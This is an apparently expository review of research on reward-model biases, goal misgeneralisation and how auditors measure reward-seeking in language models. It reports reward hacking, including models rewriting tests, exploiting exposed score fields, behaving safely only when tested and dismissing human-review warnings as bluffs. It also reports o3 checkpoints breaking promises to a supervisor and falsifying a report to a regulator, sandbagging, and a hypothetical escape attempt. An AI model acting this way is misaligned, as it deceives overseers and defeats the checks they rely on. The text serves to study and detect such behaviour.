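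Sun and colleagues also subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the activity at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that debiasing requires breaking the activity into sparse parts. That conclusion is too strong, since Fein and colleagues removed an ordinary direction with little loss of performance, though for a different bias and only in the last layer.

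### Can disagreement between people reveal the bias?

All of these repairs require someone to name the bias or recognise it on a list. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) asked when the data alone could separate legitimate factors from spurious ones. They assume that hidden factors, such as accuracy, clarity and length, underlie each prompt and answer. A group of factors is *identifiable* if the data determine it uniquely, apart from how it is written down.

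Their first theorem covers a spurious attribute that designers can name and record, such as length. It shows that one can recover the group of factors that are independent of length if changing the length changes the probability of every pattern involving the remaining factors. Independence is a demanding standard. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so thoroughness depends on length and the method discards it.

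The second theorem needs no named attribute, because it uses differences between the people who rate the answers. It shows that one can recover the factors that influence every rater, under these assumptions:

- Each rater's score is a weighted sum of the factors that matter to that person, plus independent noise.
- The distribution of scores determines its own parameters, as it does for a normal distribution.
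- With *n* factors, the data contain *n* linearly independent combinations of factor values, and the raters supply *n* linearly independent sets of weights.
- Among raters influenced by the same factors, the weights vary freely and do not follow a fixed linear relation.

The factors that raters share are the legitimate ones only if every legitimate factor influences all raters and no spurious factor does.

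Suppose accuracy, clarity and length influence one rater, and accuracy, clarity and flattery influence another. The shared factors are accuracy and clarity, as the designers would hope. Accuracy would no longer be shared if a third rater never checked facts. If length influenced all three raters, it would be a shared factor too, and as Ng and colleagues acknowledge, nothing in the ratings could then distinguish it from a legitimate one.

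Real preference data probably fail both conditions. Some raters will not check every fact, and a thorough-looking answer can impress nearly anyone. Most datasets also record a choice between two answers rather than a numerical score. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found further problems in two datasets. In PRISM, memorisation depended on which model had written an answer, and in COMMUNITY, it depended on when the researchers had recruited the user. These artifacts come from how researchers assembled the data, so varied raters would not necessarily expose them.

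The same study found that reward models overgeneralise simple cues such as length. They memorise the training pairs that contradict these cues but still apply the cues to unfamiliar answers, which optimisation tends to produce.

Ng and colleagues tested only attributes that they had named in advance and planted themselves. In one experiment, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. When they varied this link in the test data, the lowest accuracy was 60% for their method and 31% for an ordinary reward model. But a reward model that used both the legitimate and the spurious factors from their method reached 55%, so most of the improvement did not come from discarding the spurious ones. Discarding them did reduce a measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

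### When length is a merit

Removing the influence of length or structure on a reward model's scores can make those scores reflect less of what people want. Someone who asks how to change a tyre may want numbered steps, and an explanation may be longer because it is more complete. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B gave extra points for lists on how-to questions but not on a broad mixture of prompts, which could reflect a real preference for lists on how-to questions.

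The Tulu results give this objection some support. After Sun and colleagues removed the parts chosen on Skywork, Tulu was more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, so it was penalizing good formatting. Its accuracy on Normal pairs also fell by 10 points. Both answers in those pairs have the same formatting, so the edit must have removed something Tulu used to score content. Sun and colleagues suggest that it removed signals of clarity or structure. The newer models that gave lower scores to padded correct answers show that curating the training data can also overcorrect.

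He and colleagues tried to repair reward models without removing any feature. They inserted the mechanisms they had found into rejected answers and trained the models to keep scoring those answers below the preferred ones. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of such weaknesses, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples added only 2.5 points. Both kinds of training slightly lowered accuracy on a general test.

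Fein and colleagues used a narrower standard that avoids part of the objection. A reward model could take length into account, as long as padding did not push a correct answer below a wrong one. Designers can apply this standard to school maths because they can check which answers are correct. For advice about a job or a relationship, they would first have to decide which of two answers is better and whether any added length helped.

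Agreement with the user is even harder to treat as a simple bias, because agreeing is right when the user is right. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses.

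## From a proxy feature to a proxy objective

A reward model judges finished answers. The model that developers train on its scores may later work as an agent, taking many actions in a row to achieve a result, such as a working program. Like a hiring model, an agent can rely on bad features. It can also acquire a goal nobody intended and find new ways to reach it.

### Objectives, habits and errors

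Langosco and colleagues (2022) described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this agent, along with a pneumonia classifier, as a famous case of a model that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

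Collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level. Reaching the end is a *proxy objective* if the agent pursues it across situations, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a model behaves competently outside its training situations but pursues the wrong goal.

Suppose the designers put the coin to the left of the agent and a wall across its usual route to the right. What happens next depends on what the agent has learned:

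| What the agent has learned | What it does |
|---|---|
| The intended goal | Goes left and takes the coin |
| A proxy objective, reaching the right-hand end | Ignores the coin and finds a way past the wall |
| A habit of pressing "right" | Ignores the coin and pushes against the wall |
| Too little to cope with the new level | Blunders about and reaches neither |

Moving the coin without adding the wall would show that the agent doesn't seek coins, but not whether it has another goal or only a habit. A proxy feature is part of the input, such as a gap in a résumé, and a screening model responds to it in a single step. A proxy objective is a result that an agent can reach through different actions in different situations.

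For a chatbot, the equivalent of the wall is news about its graders. Suppose a chatbot pads its answers because a reward model scored long ones highly, and its developers then tell it that graders have started to like answers that end with a proverb. If the chatbot only has a habit of padding, it will keep padding, but if it pursues high scores, it will start adding proverbs, even though training never rewarded them. Researchers have used this test on a model they deliberately trained to please reward models. A chatbot that is only trying to be helpful might also add proverbs if it took the news as a request, so a better version of the test makes the graders' preference conflict with what the user wants.

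### Four premises

An auditor who hopes to find a proxy objective with the methods that work on screening models needs four things to be true:

1. The objective depends on something the auditor can vary.
2. The auditor can name the objective or search for it.
3. Testing the model does not itself change its behaviour.
4. What the auditor finds in the tested situations holds elsewhere.

All four are fairly safe for a résumé filter, though a search can miss features and a filter may behave differently on unusual résumés. For an agent, each is open to an objection in principle.

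An auditor can change the name on a résumé to test whether a model relies on it. But a model that pursues high scores acts on its beliefs about its grader, which the auditor can't edit as text. The auditor can describe a different grader in the prompt, but the model may not believe the description. Højmark and colleagues instead change the belief through further training. Even that won't help if the objective affects behaviour only when a rare opportunity arises. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents that might do nothing dangerous until they could confidently take permanent control. Nobody can safely give a model that opportunity, and a simulated one might not convince it.

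A model's objective is hard to identify because many different goals lead to the same actions in almost every situation. Someone looking for a proxy feature in a loan model can start from the applications, but a goal may concern events that appear in no input, such as whether the developers will keep using the model. An agent may also have several drives that together score well in training, rather than a single goal.

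A résumé filter gives the same answer whether or not an auditor is watching, but an agent that pursues good evaluations has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being evaluated. A test can therefore produce the good behaviour it was supposed to measure.

The most basic doubt is whether findings from tested situations generalise, because it remains even if the agent is perfectly open and never notices a test. If two goals call for the same actions in every situation tested so far, more testing in those situations cannot show which goal the agent has.

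### Goals that fit the same training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. In one example, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that an engineer has labeled correctly. The model might learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. Both score perfectly in training, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also labels a later test containing such bugs, a model that predicts the engineer's answers will score higher, just as the model that predicted medical spending did.

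In the theorem, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, *U* is the goal that training rewards, and *Ũ* is some other goal.

- Training is *ambiguous* between *U* and *Ũ* if, in every training situation, the same policies are best for both.
- *Ũ* *diverges substantially* from *U* if, in some situation, every policy that is best for *Ũ* does very badly on *U*.
- An agent is *robustly capable* in a set of situations if it follows a best policy in each of them.

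Suppose that training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, and that it may produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training situations. Then it may produce an agent that pursues *Ũ*. The proof uses an agent that pursues *Ũ* perfectly everywhere. Its actions in the training situations are also best for *U*, so training may produce it, but it does very badly on *U* where the goals diverge.

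Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty by letting *U* reward the answer most likely to be true and *Ũ* reward the answer that matches the evaluator's. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training is ambiguous between the two. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce one that simulates the evaluator, even though all the feedback was correct.

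Feedback that contains mistakes can be worse. If the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, it gets more reward by repeating them than by telling the truth, so every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This companion result needs extra assumptions, including that the agent's answer affects only its reward. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm because the agent's best guess at the truth may still be the answer most likely to be rewarded.

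The main theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training might produce either agent. The theorem shows only that training may produce the evaluator's imitator, not how likely this is. It would hold whether one training run in a million produced the imitator or nearly all of them did. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both.

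The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not rule out finding the fault afterwards. An auditor who examines a model's internal activity has evidence beyond its behaviour, and so does a developer who uses that activity to give feedback.

Testing the model in new situations can also help, even when nobody knows the right answer. An auditor could take a long program and add a comment that would reassure the engineer without changing how the program runs. If the model's verdict improves, the model is probably responding to whatever would persuade the engineer. An honest model that was unsure about the code might also treat the comment as evidence, so the auditor would need to try several such edits.

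### What maze agents learned to seek

In practice, training produces some goals more readily than others, and researchers can measure this bias. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in mazes eight squares wide. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with another goal, and some trained in mazes with an extra object that gave no reward.

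An agent could find a red cross by seeking red things or by seeking crosses. To see which goals the agents had learned, Brown and Young placed each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never marked a goal. Each agent ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

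Training didn't require the agents to choose sensibly between unfamiliar objects, but most did. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score similar to a chess rating. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

The choices also showed which feature the agents preferred in the ambiguous cases. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Across all the agents, shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. Earlier research had found the same bias in image classifiers of this design. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

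Earlier goals also persisted after the agent trained on later ones. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought blue things and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent relied more on the shared feature and learned less about the new feature.

To predict such results from an agent's training history, Brown and Young built a method called *latent policy gradients*. It treats the value *v* of an object as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Faced with objects *a* and *b*, the agent should reach *a* first with probability

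e^*v*ₐ / (e^*v*ₐ + e^*v*ᵦ + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Each stage of training raises the value of the current goal towards a fixed level, and divides the increase between its features according to how readily the network learns each one.

Suppose the fixed level is 2, every value starts at 0, and the network learns all features equally well.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
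|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 1 more, half of it to the cross shape. If this agent then encounters a blue diamond and a blue cross, the formula gives a 51% chance that it reaches the diamond first and a 31% chance that it reaches the cross first, even though crosses were its most recent goal.

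The full method also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to all the agents together, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28% on the same measure, so an agent's earlier training matters too. When Brown and Young compared the two objects alone and left out runs that reached neither, the full method scored 79.03%.

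The order of the stages mattered less than the worked example suggests. A version that ignored order scored 87.10%. Order effects exist in the data, but they explain little of the variation, and the method may not describe them well.

Brown and Young calculated these accuracy figures on the same agents they had used to fit the method. But a separate measure of error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, about half the error of 0.378 from guessing that every outcome is equally likely.

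A few simple regularities covered most of the choices, which is encouraging for the premise that findings carry over to untested situations. However, all the tests used the same kind of maze, one type of network and one training run per agent. The designers had also chosen the colours and shapes, so nobody had to discover which features mattered.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A maze has a few objects that could become goals. Developers train a language model on many kinds of task, and a high score is the only thing all the tasks reward. *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. Training does not inevitably produce it, because a model can learn actions that score well without representing the score.

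*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking would take over. Suppose a model reasons about how to get reward in a share *p* of its attempts. Let *R* be its average reward when it does this and *L* its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*L*,

and the pressure to reason about reward more often is proportional to

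*p*(1 − *p*)(*R* − *L*).

If the model reasons about reward in 1 attempt in 1,000 and scores 0.2 higher when it does, the pressure is only 0.0002. In the other 999 attempts, it practices the task itself. Once *L* reaches *R*, the pressure disappears.

Training on varied tasks changes this. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the tendency to think about the grader carries over fully between them while task-specific tricks don't carry over at all. The pressure toward thinking about the grader then adds up across tasks, making it 100 times as large, but practice on one task still doesn't improve *L* on the others. In simulations, the rarer this reasoning was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking took over. The boundary at which it took over was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

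The conclusion depends on how well each skill transfers, which nobody has measured for a large model. General reasoning about a task may transfer as well as reasoning about its grader. The simulations also sort every attempt into one of two kinds and assume that progress on one kind doesn't help the other. *Physics of RL* states these simplifications and proposes testing them on small language models with known tendencies.

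Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it against training runs. It leads to a similar prediction: with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

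A trait can also spread without being rewarded, as long as it accompanies something that is rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to how closely it is associated with reproductive success. In a simulation where the trait was not part of the reward, the equation matched its rise very closely. A trait that never appeared could not spread, however useful it might have been. Likewise, *p* in the toy model has to start above zero.

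Not all real training runs lead to reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

Experiments at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning show how hard it could be to notice such changes from ordinary scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on language models trained in four environments, each with a loophole that nobody told them to use. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes:

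- They behaved safely only in situations that resembled a test.
- They exaggerated how likely their answers were to be correct.
- They copied text to raise an automatic score.
- They changed a score field that the environment had left exposed.

In some cases, performance on the intended task stayed the same or improved while the exploitation grew. A developer who tracked only that performance would have thought the training run was successful.

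Some of these exploits carried over to other settings, but the transfer was limited. A model with a general goal of scoring well should exploit loopholes wherever they exist, so limited transfer suggests something between a narrow habit and a general objective. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly argues that current models' behaviour increasingly resembles a general motive, though it is still somewhat incoherent. These models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program.

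### Motives that look alike

Reward is also only one of several things that a high-scoring agent might pursue. Redwood Research uses the name *fitness-seekers* for agents that pursue success in training or selection, or something very close to it. An agent might seek reward on the whole task, or only the part of the reward that reinforces its current action. For an action at step *t*, that part is the *return*,

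*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Another agent might seek influence, meaning that it tries to be the version that developers keep and deploy.

Language models often get a single reward at the end of a task. If the discount factor γ is 1, the return on every action equals the reward for the whole task. An agent that seeks the return on its current action then behaves exactly like one that seeks the reward for the whole task, and no record of such training could distinguish them. The difference could still matter later, because an agent that cares only about its current action has less reason to cooperate with its own future actions in a long plan.

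An *honest test* can separate some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own training in a sealed-off computer system, where it can set its reward as high as it likes. The model can infer that accepting may lead the developers not to deploy it. The table shows how idealised agents would respond if they believed the offer.

| What the agent pursues | Ordinary task with one final score | Honest offer of unlimited reward |
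|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Works for a high score | Accepts |
| Return on the current action | Works for a high score | Accepts |
| Influence after deployment | Works for a high score | Refuses |
| A long-term goal that deployment would help | Works for a high score | Refuses |
| The intended goal | Does the task well | Refuses |

Accepting the offer is good evidence of a bad motive. But agents that pursue influence or a hidden long-term goal also refuse it, so refusal is only weak evidence of a good motive. Redwood Research considers those agents more dangerous than the ones that accept. Real agents probably have a mix of these motives, which would make the distinctions in the table even less clear.

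The test also depends on the model believing the offer. A reward-seeking model may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it accepts and then train it to refuse. Developers could try to earn a reputation for honesty, or train the model to believe them, but neither is sure to work. Training the model directly on the test makes the results harder to interpret. If the model then refused every offer, developers couldn't tell from the refusals whether it had stopped seeking reward, learned to disbelieve the offer, or begun to protect its chances of deployment.

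## Testing an objective by changing what the model believes

An auditor can also use training to give a model a false belief, then see how its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Unlike the counterfactual pairs for hiring models, in which one model judged two versions of a résumé, their method gives the same task to two copies of one model that hold opposite beliefs about what their grader rewards. If the copies behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on that belief.

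### Why a note in the prompt is not enough

Putting the belief in the prompt would be much easier, for example by adding a note that the grader rewards double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. But the claim is false and implausible, so the model may not believe it. A capable model may also recognise the note as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. Given such a note, GPT-5.5 wrote in its reasoning, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

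Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt version anyway. It worked on models they had explicitly instructed to please one party, but gave unstable results on others. With the note in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over two rivals by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", it favoured the rivals by 9 and 5 points instead.

The prompt version also did not show a consistent rise in reward-seeking between an early and a late checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers count this against the prompt version because they expected a rise and found one with their other method. That argument is partly circular, since they were trying to find out whether reward-seeking rises. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have hidden a rise. GPT-5.5's change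 of direction is better evidence that the prompt version is unreliable.

### Teaching the belief through documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on invented documents set in a world where a chosen claim is true. The researchers write a description of that world, and a language model turns it into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, totalling roughly 10 million tokens. One is a transcript of a company meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotes a commitment and not just a matter of style. The model learns to predict this text, much as it first learned from web pages. The test prompt then doesn't have to mention the belief, so it contains no stated conflict that the model could recognise as a test.

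The documents describe what graders and other parties prefer, but never how AI models respond, because a model could copy any response they described. Anthropic had earlier trained models on documents about a fictional Claude that is driven to maximise reward. A model that exploited loopholes after such training might only be imitating the character.

As with the chatbot that added proverbs, a single instilled belief proves little. A model that learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to for-loops may write more of them because it infers that users like them too, or because the documents brought them to mind. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions.

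They therefore set the grader, G, against a rival authority, D. One copy of the model learns that G prefers a feature *f* and D prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*),

where R is the share of outputs that have the feature. Both copies train on equal amounts of text about each authority, so mere exposure to the feature should largely cancel out. A model that serves the rival should produce a negative gap.

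### Breaking a promise to please the grader

In one test, an agent has to edit a file to finish a programming task. To get permission to use the editing tool, the agent must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

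| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints come from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Percentage points can understate a change when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers usually measure the gap in log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). On that scale, the late gap is 1.90 − (−2.31), or about 4.2, and the early gap is about 0.7.

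The late checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Almost the whole gap between the two copies arose because the other copy became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke their promises much less often than the original model. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who the documents said valued it. Comparing either copy with the original would have mixed this effect with reward-seeking.

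Each percentage comes from about 300 runs of a single finetuned copy, so finetuning another copy might give a different figure. When the researchers repeated the finetuning five times on a smaller model, the results varied by 4 to 6 points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger. This variation could explain part of the early 16-point gap, but it could hardly explain a 78-point gap.

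In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Coding style over the course of training

Honesty is a loaded subject, so Højmark and colleagues also used three choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and two ways of handling errors. They compared four authorities, the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, in pairs. For each of four checkpoints, they finetuned 36 models and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

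Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew during training, while the gaps between those three changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents, all the gaps should have grown.

The rise varied by task. It was clear for short Python problems and for the promise test, which the researchers also scored for coding style. On a set of longer programming exercises, the estimated probability that the gap had grown at all was only 60% to 81%, depending on the rival. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that some tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or that models may recall the documents less often on them.

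### Models with known preferences

Nobody knows o3's true objective, so the researchers tested the method on *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known flaw. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured. For example, the grader gap against users was 81 points for the version trained to please the grader.

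On the other three sets of tasks, the results for the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to poor training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. Training had moved the gap towards users on every set of tasks, which supports their explanation. But an auditor with only the finished model would have concluded that it slightly preferred the grader.

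Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent test. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by changing the tests that scored them, a kind of cheating the documents didn't mention. For comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. These figures fit Redwood's separate observation that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

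Still, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same project, points out that each of these models provides only a yes-or-no check. In a better test, researchers would adjust, by known amounts, how strongly models aim to satisfy the grader, and check whether the measured gap changes accordingly.

### Whether the finetuned copy is still the same model

The researchers measured finetuned copies of the model but drew conclusions about the original. If finetuning changes more than the intended belief, the copies may be poor evidence about the original. The researchers reply that the finetuning documents never demonstrate any behaviour and that the method mostly recovered the known preferences of their model organisms. But they did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

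The researchers' own checks show that SDF had some side effects. The three model organisms took the action their favoured authority wanted in 67% to 72% of cases before SDF and in 37% to 46% afterwards. The later rate was still about three times the rate for either of the other two authorities tested. After SDF, the cheating gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of runs, no more than the ordinary version, but it still passed an impossible test more often, by writing a special case into its program.

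Side effects of the extra training could be a bigger problem for released models than for the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training to undo. *11 open empirical problems* describes a hypothetical case in which a finished model is taught its lab's administrator password through documents and then tries to break out. The model may have been willing to do so all along, or the extra training may have undone its safety training.

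Differences in recall are harder to dismiss, and they may explain part of the growth in the grader gap. All four checkpoints could state the grader's preferences when asked, but the later ones mentioned the documents' claims more often while working. On ten of the task sets, about 1% of the longest stretches of reasoning mentioned these claims at the early checkpoint, compared with 11% at the late one.

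To test this, the researchers kept only the runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference. The average grader gap still grew against all three rivals, but the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of those ten task sets, and none on several. Those few runs may also be unusual, because a model that mentions its grader unprompted may already be more inclined to please the grader.

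On the four task sets where the researchers checked, the models hardly ever mentioned anyone's preferences in their reasoning except the grader's, which they mentioned far more often. This weakens the case for using a rival, which is meant to stop the model from assuming that everyone wants what the grader wants. A model that forgets the rival's preference can still make that assumption. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes but not that the leadership liked double quotes, and it used single quotes.

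The researchers' recall results partly answer this objection. Each model organism best remembered the preferences of the authority it favoured, so remembering mainly the grader's preferences may itself be a sign of reward-seeking. The promise test is less open to the objection, because a model doesn't need to remember any document to know that a supervisor wants it to keep its promise.

### Whether the belief is real

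The method also assumes that the model acts on the instilled belief as it would on a real one. Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model expressed this view when asked directly and defended it in debate. They then trained it on programming tasks that it could cheat on.

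Earlier research found that models that learn to cheat in this way often start to misbehave more widely, and that telling them during training that cheating is acceptable prevents this. If the documents had given the model a working belief that cheating was acceptable, they should have had the same effect. Instead, the model scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. A prompt with a similar message did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

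Documents did work when Jose and Stastny used them to create a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, instead of overriding an old one. The coding-style results are therefore probably more reliable than the honesty results, since a grader's preference for certain quotation marks is new to a model, but the model may already have firm expectations about what graders and developers want when it comes to honesty. Jose and Stastny also studied the effects of later training, whereas Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after SDF.

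Højmark and colleagues also searched about 80,000 outputs for signs of suspicion that someone had planted the information to test the model. They found one example, in which a cheating model's output raised the possibility that the grading rules might be a "red herring". The search could detect only suspicion that appeared in the written output. They are also unsure whether SDF will keep working on more capable models.

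### What kind of reward-seeker

A model may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The grader gap would be the same in both cases.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of checkpoints from the same o3 run. The model gets an instruction about which number to give and a hint that an odd number earns a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint instead of the instruction more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The late checkpoint did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". When the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint anyway.

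In the comments on that post, one of the researchers rejected the conclusion that the model simply wanted reward on the task, writing that "we can't tell what it is". A reader objected that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such obvious misbehaviour. The researcher replied that a model could reasonably expect its developers not to retrain it over a toy exploit, so even a model with such a goal would have little to lose. The reply is persuasive for this low-stakes test, but an honest offer of unlimited reward would better distinguish a desire for reward on the task from a hidden long-term goal.

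*11 open empirical problems* proposes instead changing the model's belief about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that seeks approval for its own sake should keep pleasing a powerless grader, while one that seeks approval as a means to its long-term goals should stop. No results are available yet.

### Awareness of graders and tests

Developers have also found internal signs that models track graders without mentioning them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

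Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

A model can be aware of a grader without seeking its approval, just as a student may know that an essay will be graded and still write what they believe. The suppression experiment comes closer to showing reliance because it changed the representation of grading and measured the effect. However, that representation may also carry information about what makes a good answer.

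Models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 could tell real usage data from artificial recreations 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 4.7. SDF keeps the grader's supposed preferences out of the prompt, but it does not stop a model from recognising that the task is artificial. Both copies may recognise this and still act on different beliefs about the grader, so the difference in their behaviour can remain informative even when neither behaves as it would in real use.

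### Other traits and other suspects

In principle, the same method could measure any trait that depends on a belief, but an attempt to test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows how it can go wrong. The researchers finetuned Kimi K2.5 to believe that if it scored too highly on a test of ability, its developers would make it unlearn what it knew. The model sometimes underperformed on purpose. But its reasoning showed that it sometimes did badly because it believed the unlearning had already happened and had left it unable to do well.

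A negative result can be just as hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the finetuning was poorly set up. Both explanations are possible for the measurement on Olmo 3 that found no effect.

The auditor must also decide in advance which authorities to compare. A large grader gap shows that the grader has more influence than the chosen rival, but something else, such as OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, could have even more. A model influenced mainly by someone the auditor hadn't thought of might show only small gaps in every comparison.

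## Auditing a model for an objective nobody has named

Højmark and colleagues could compare only the authorities they had thought of. An auditor with no candidates in mind has to search more widely, and researchers need a way to tell whether such a search works.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and other teams examine the model without knowing what the flaw is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can grade their reports. Nobody could grade an audit of an ordinary commercial model this way, because its true objective is as unobservable as medical need was in the insurance claims.

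A good game also includes clean models, since otherwise an auditor could catch every flaw by condemning every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues required auditors, in order to win, to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to every clean one. The auditors also had to give evidence that a referee found clear enough.

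### A model that pleases reward models

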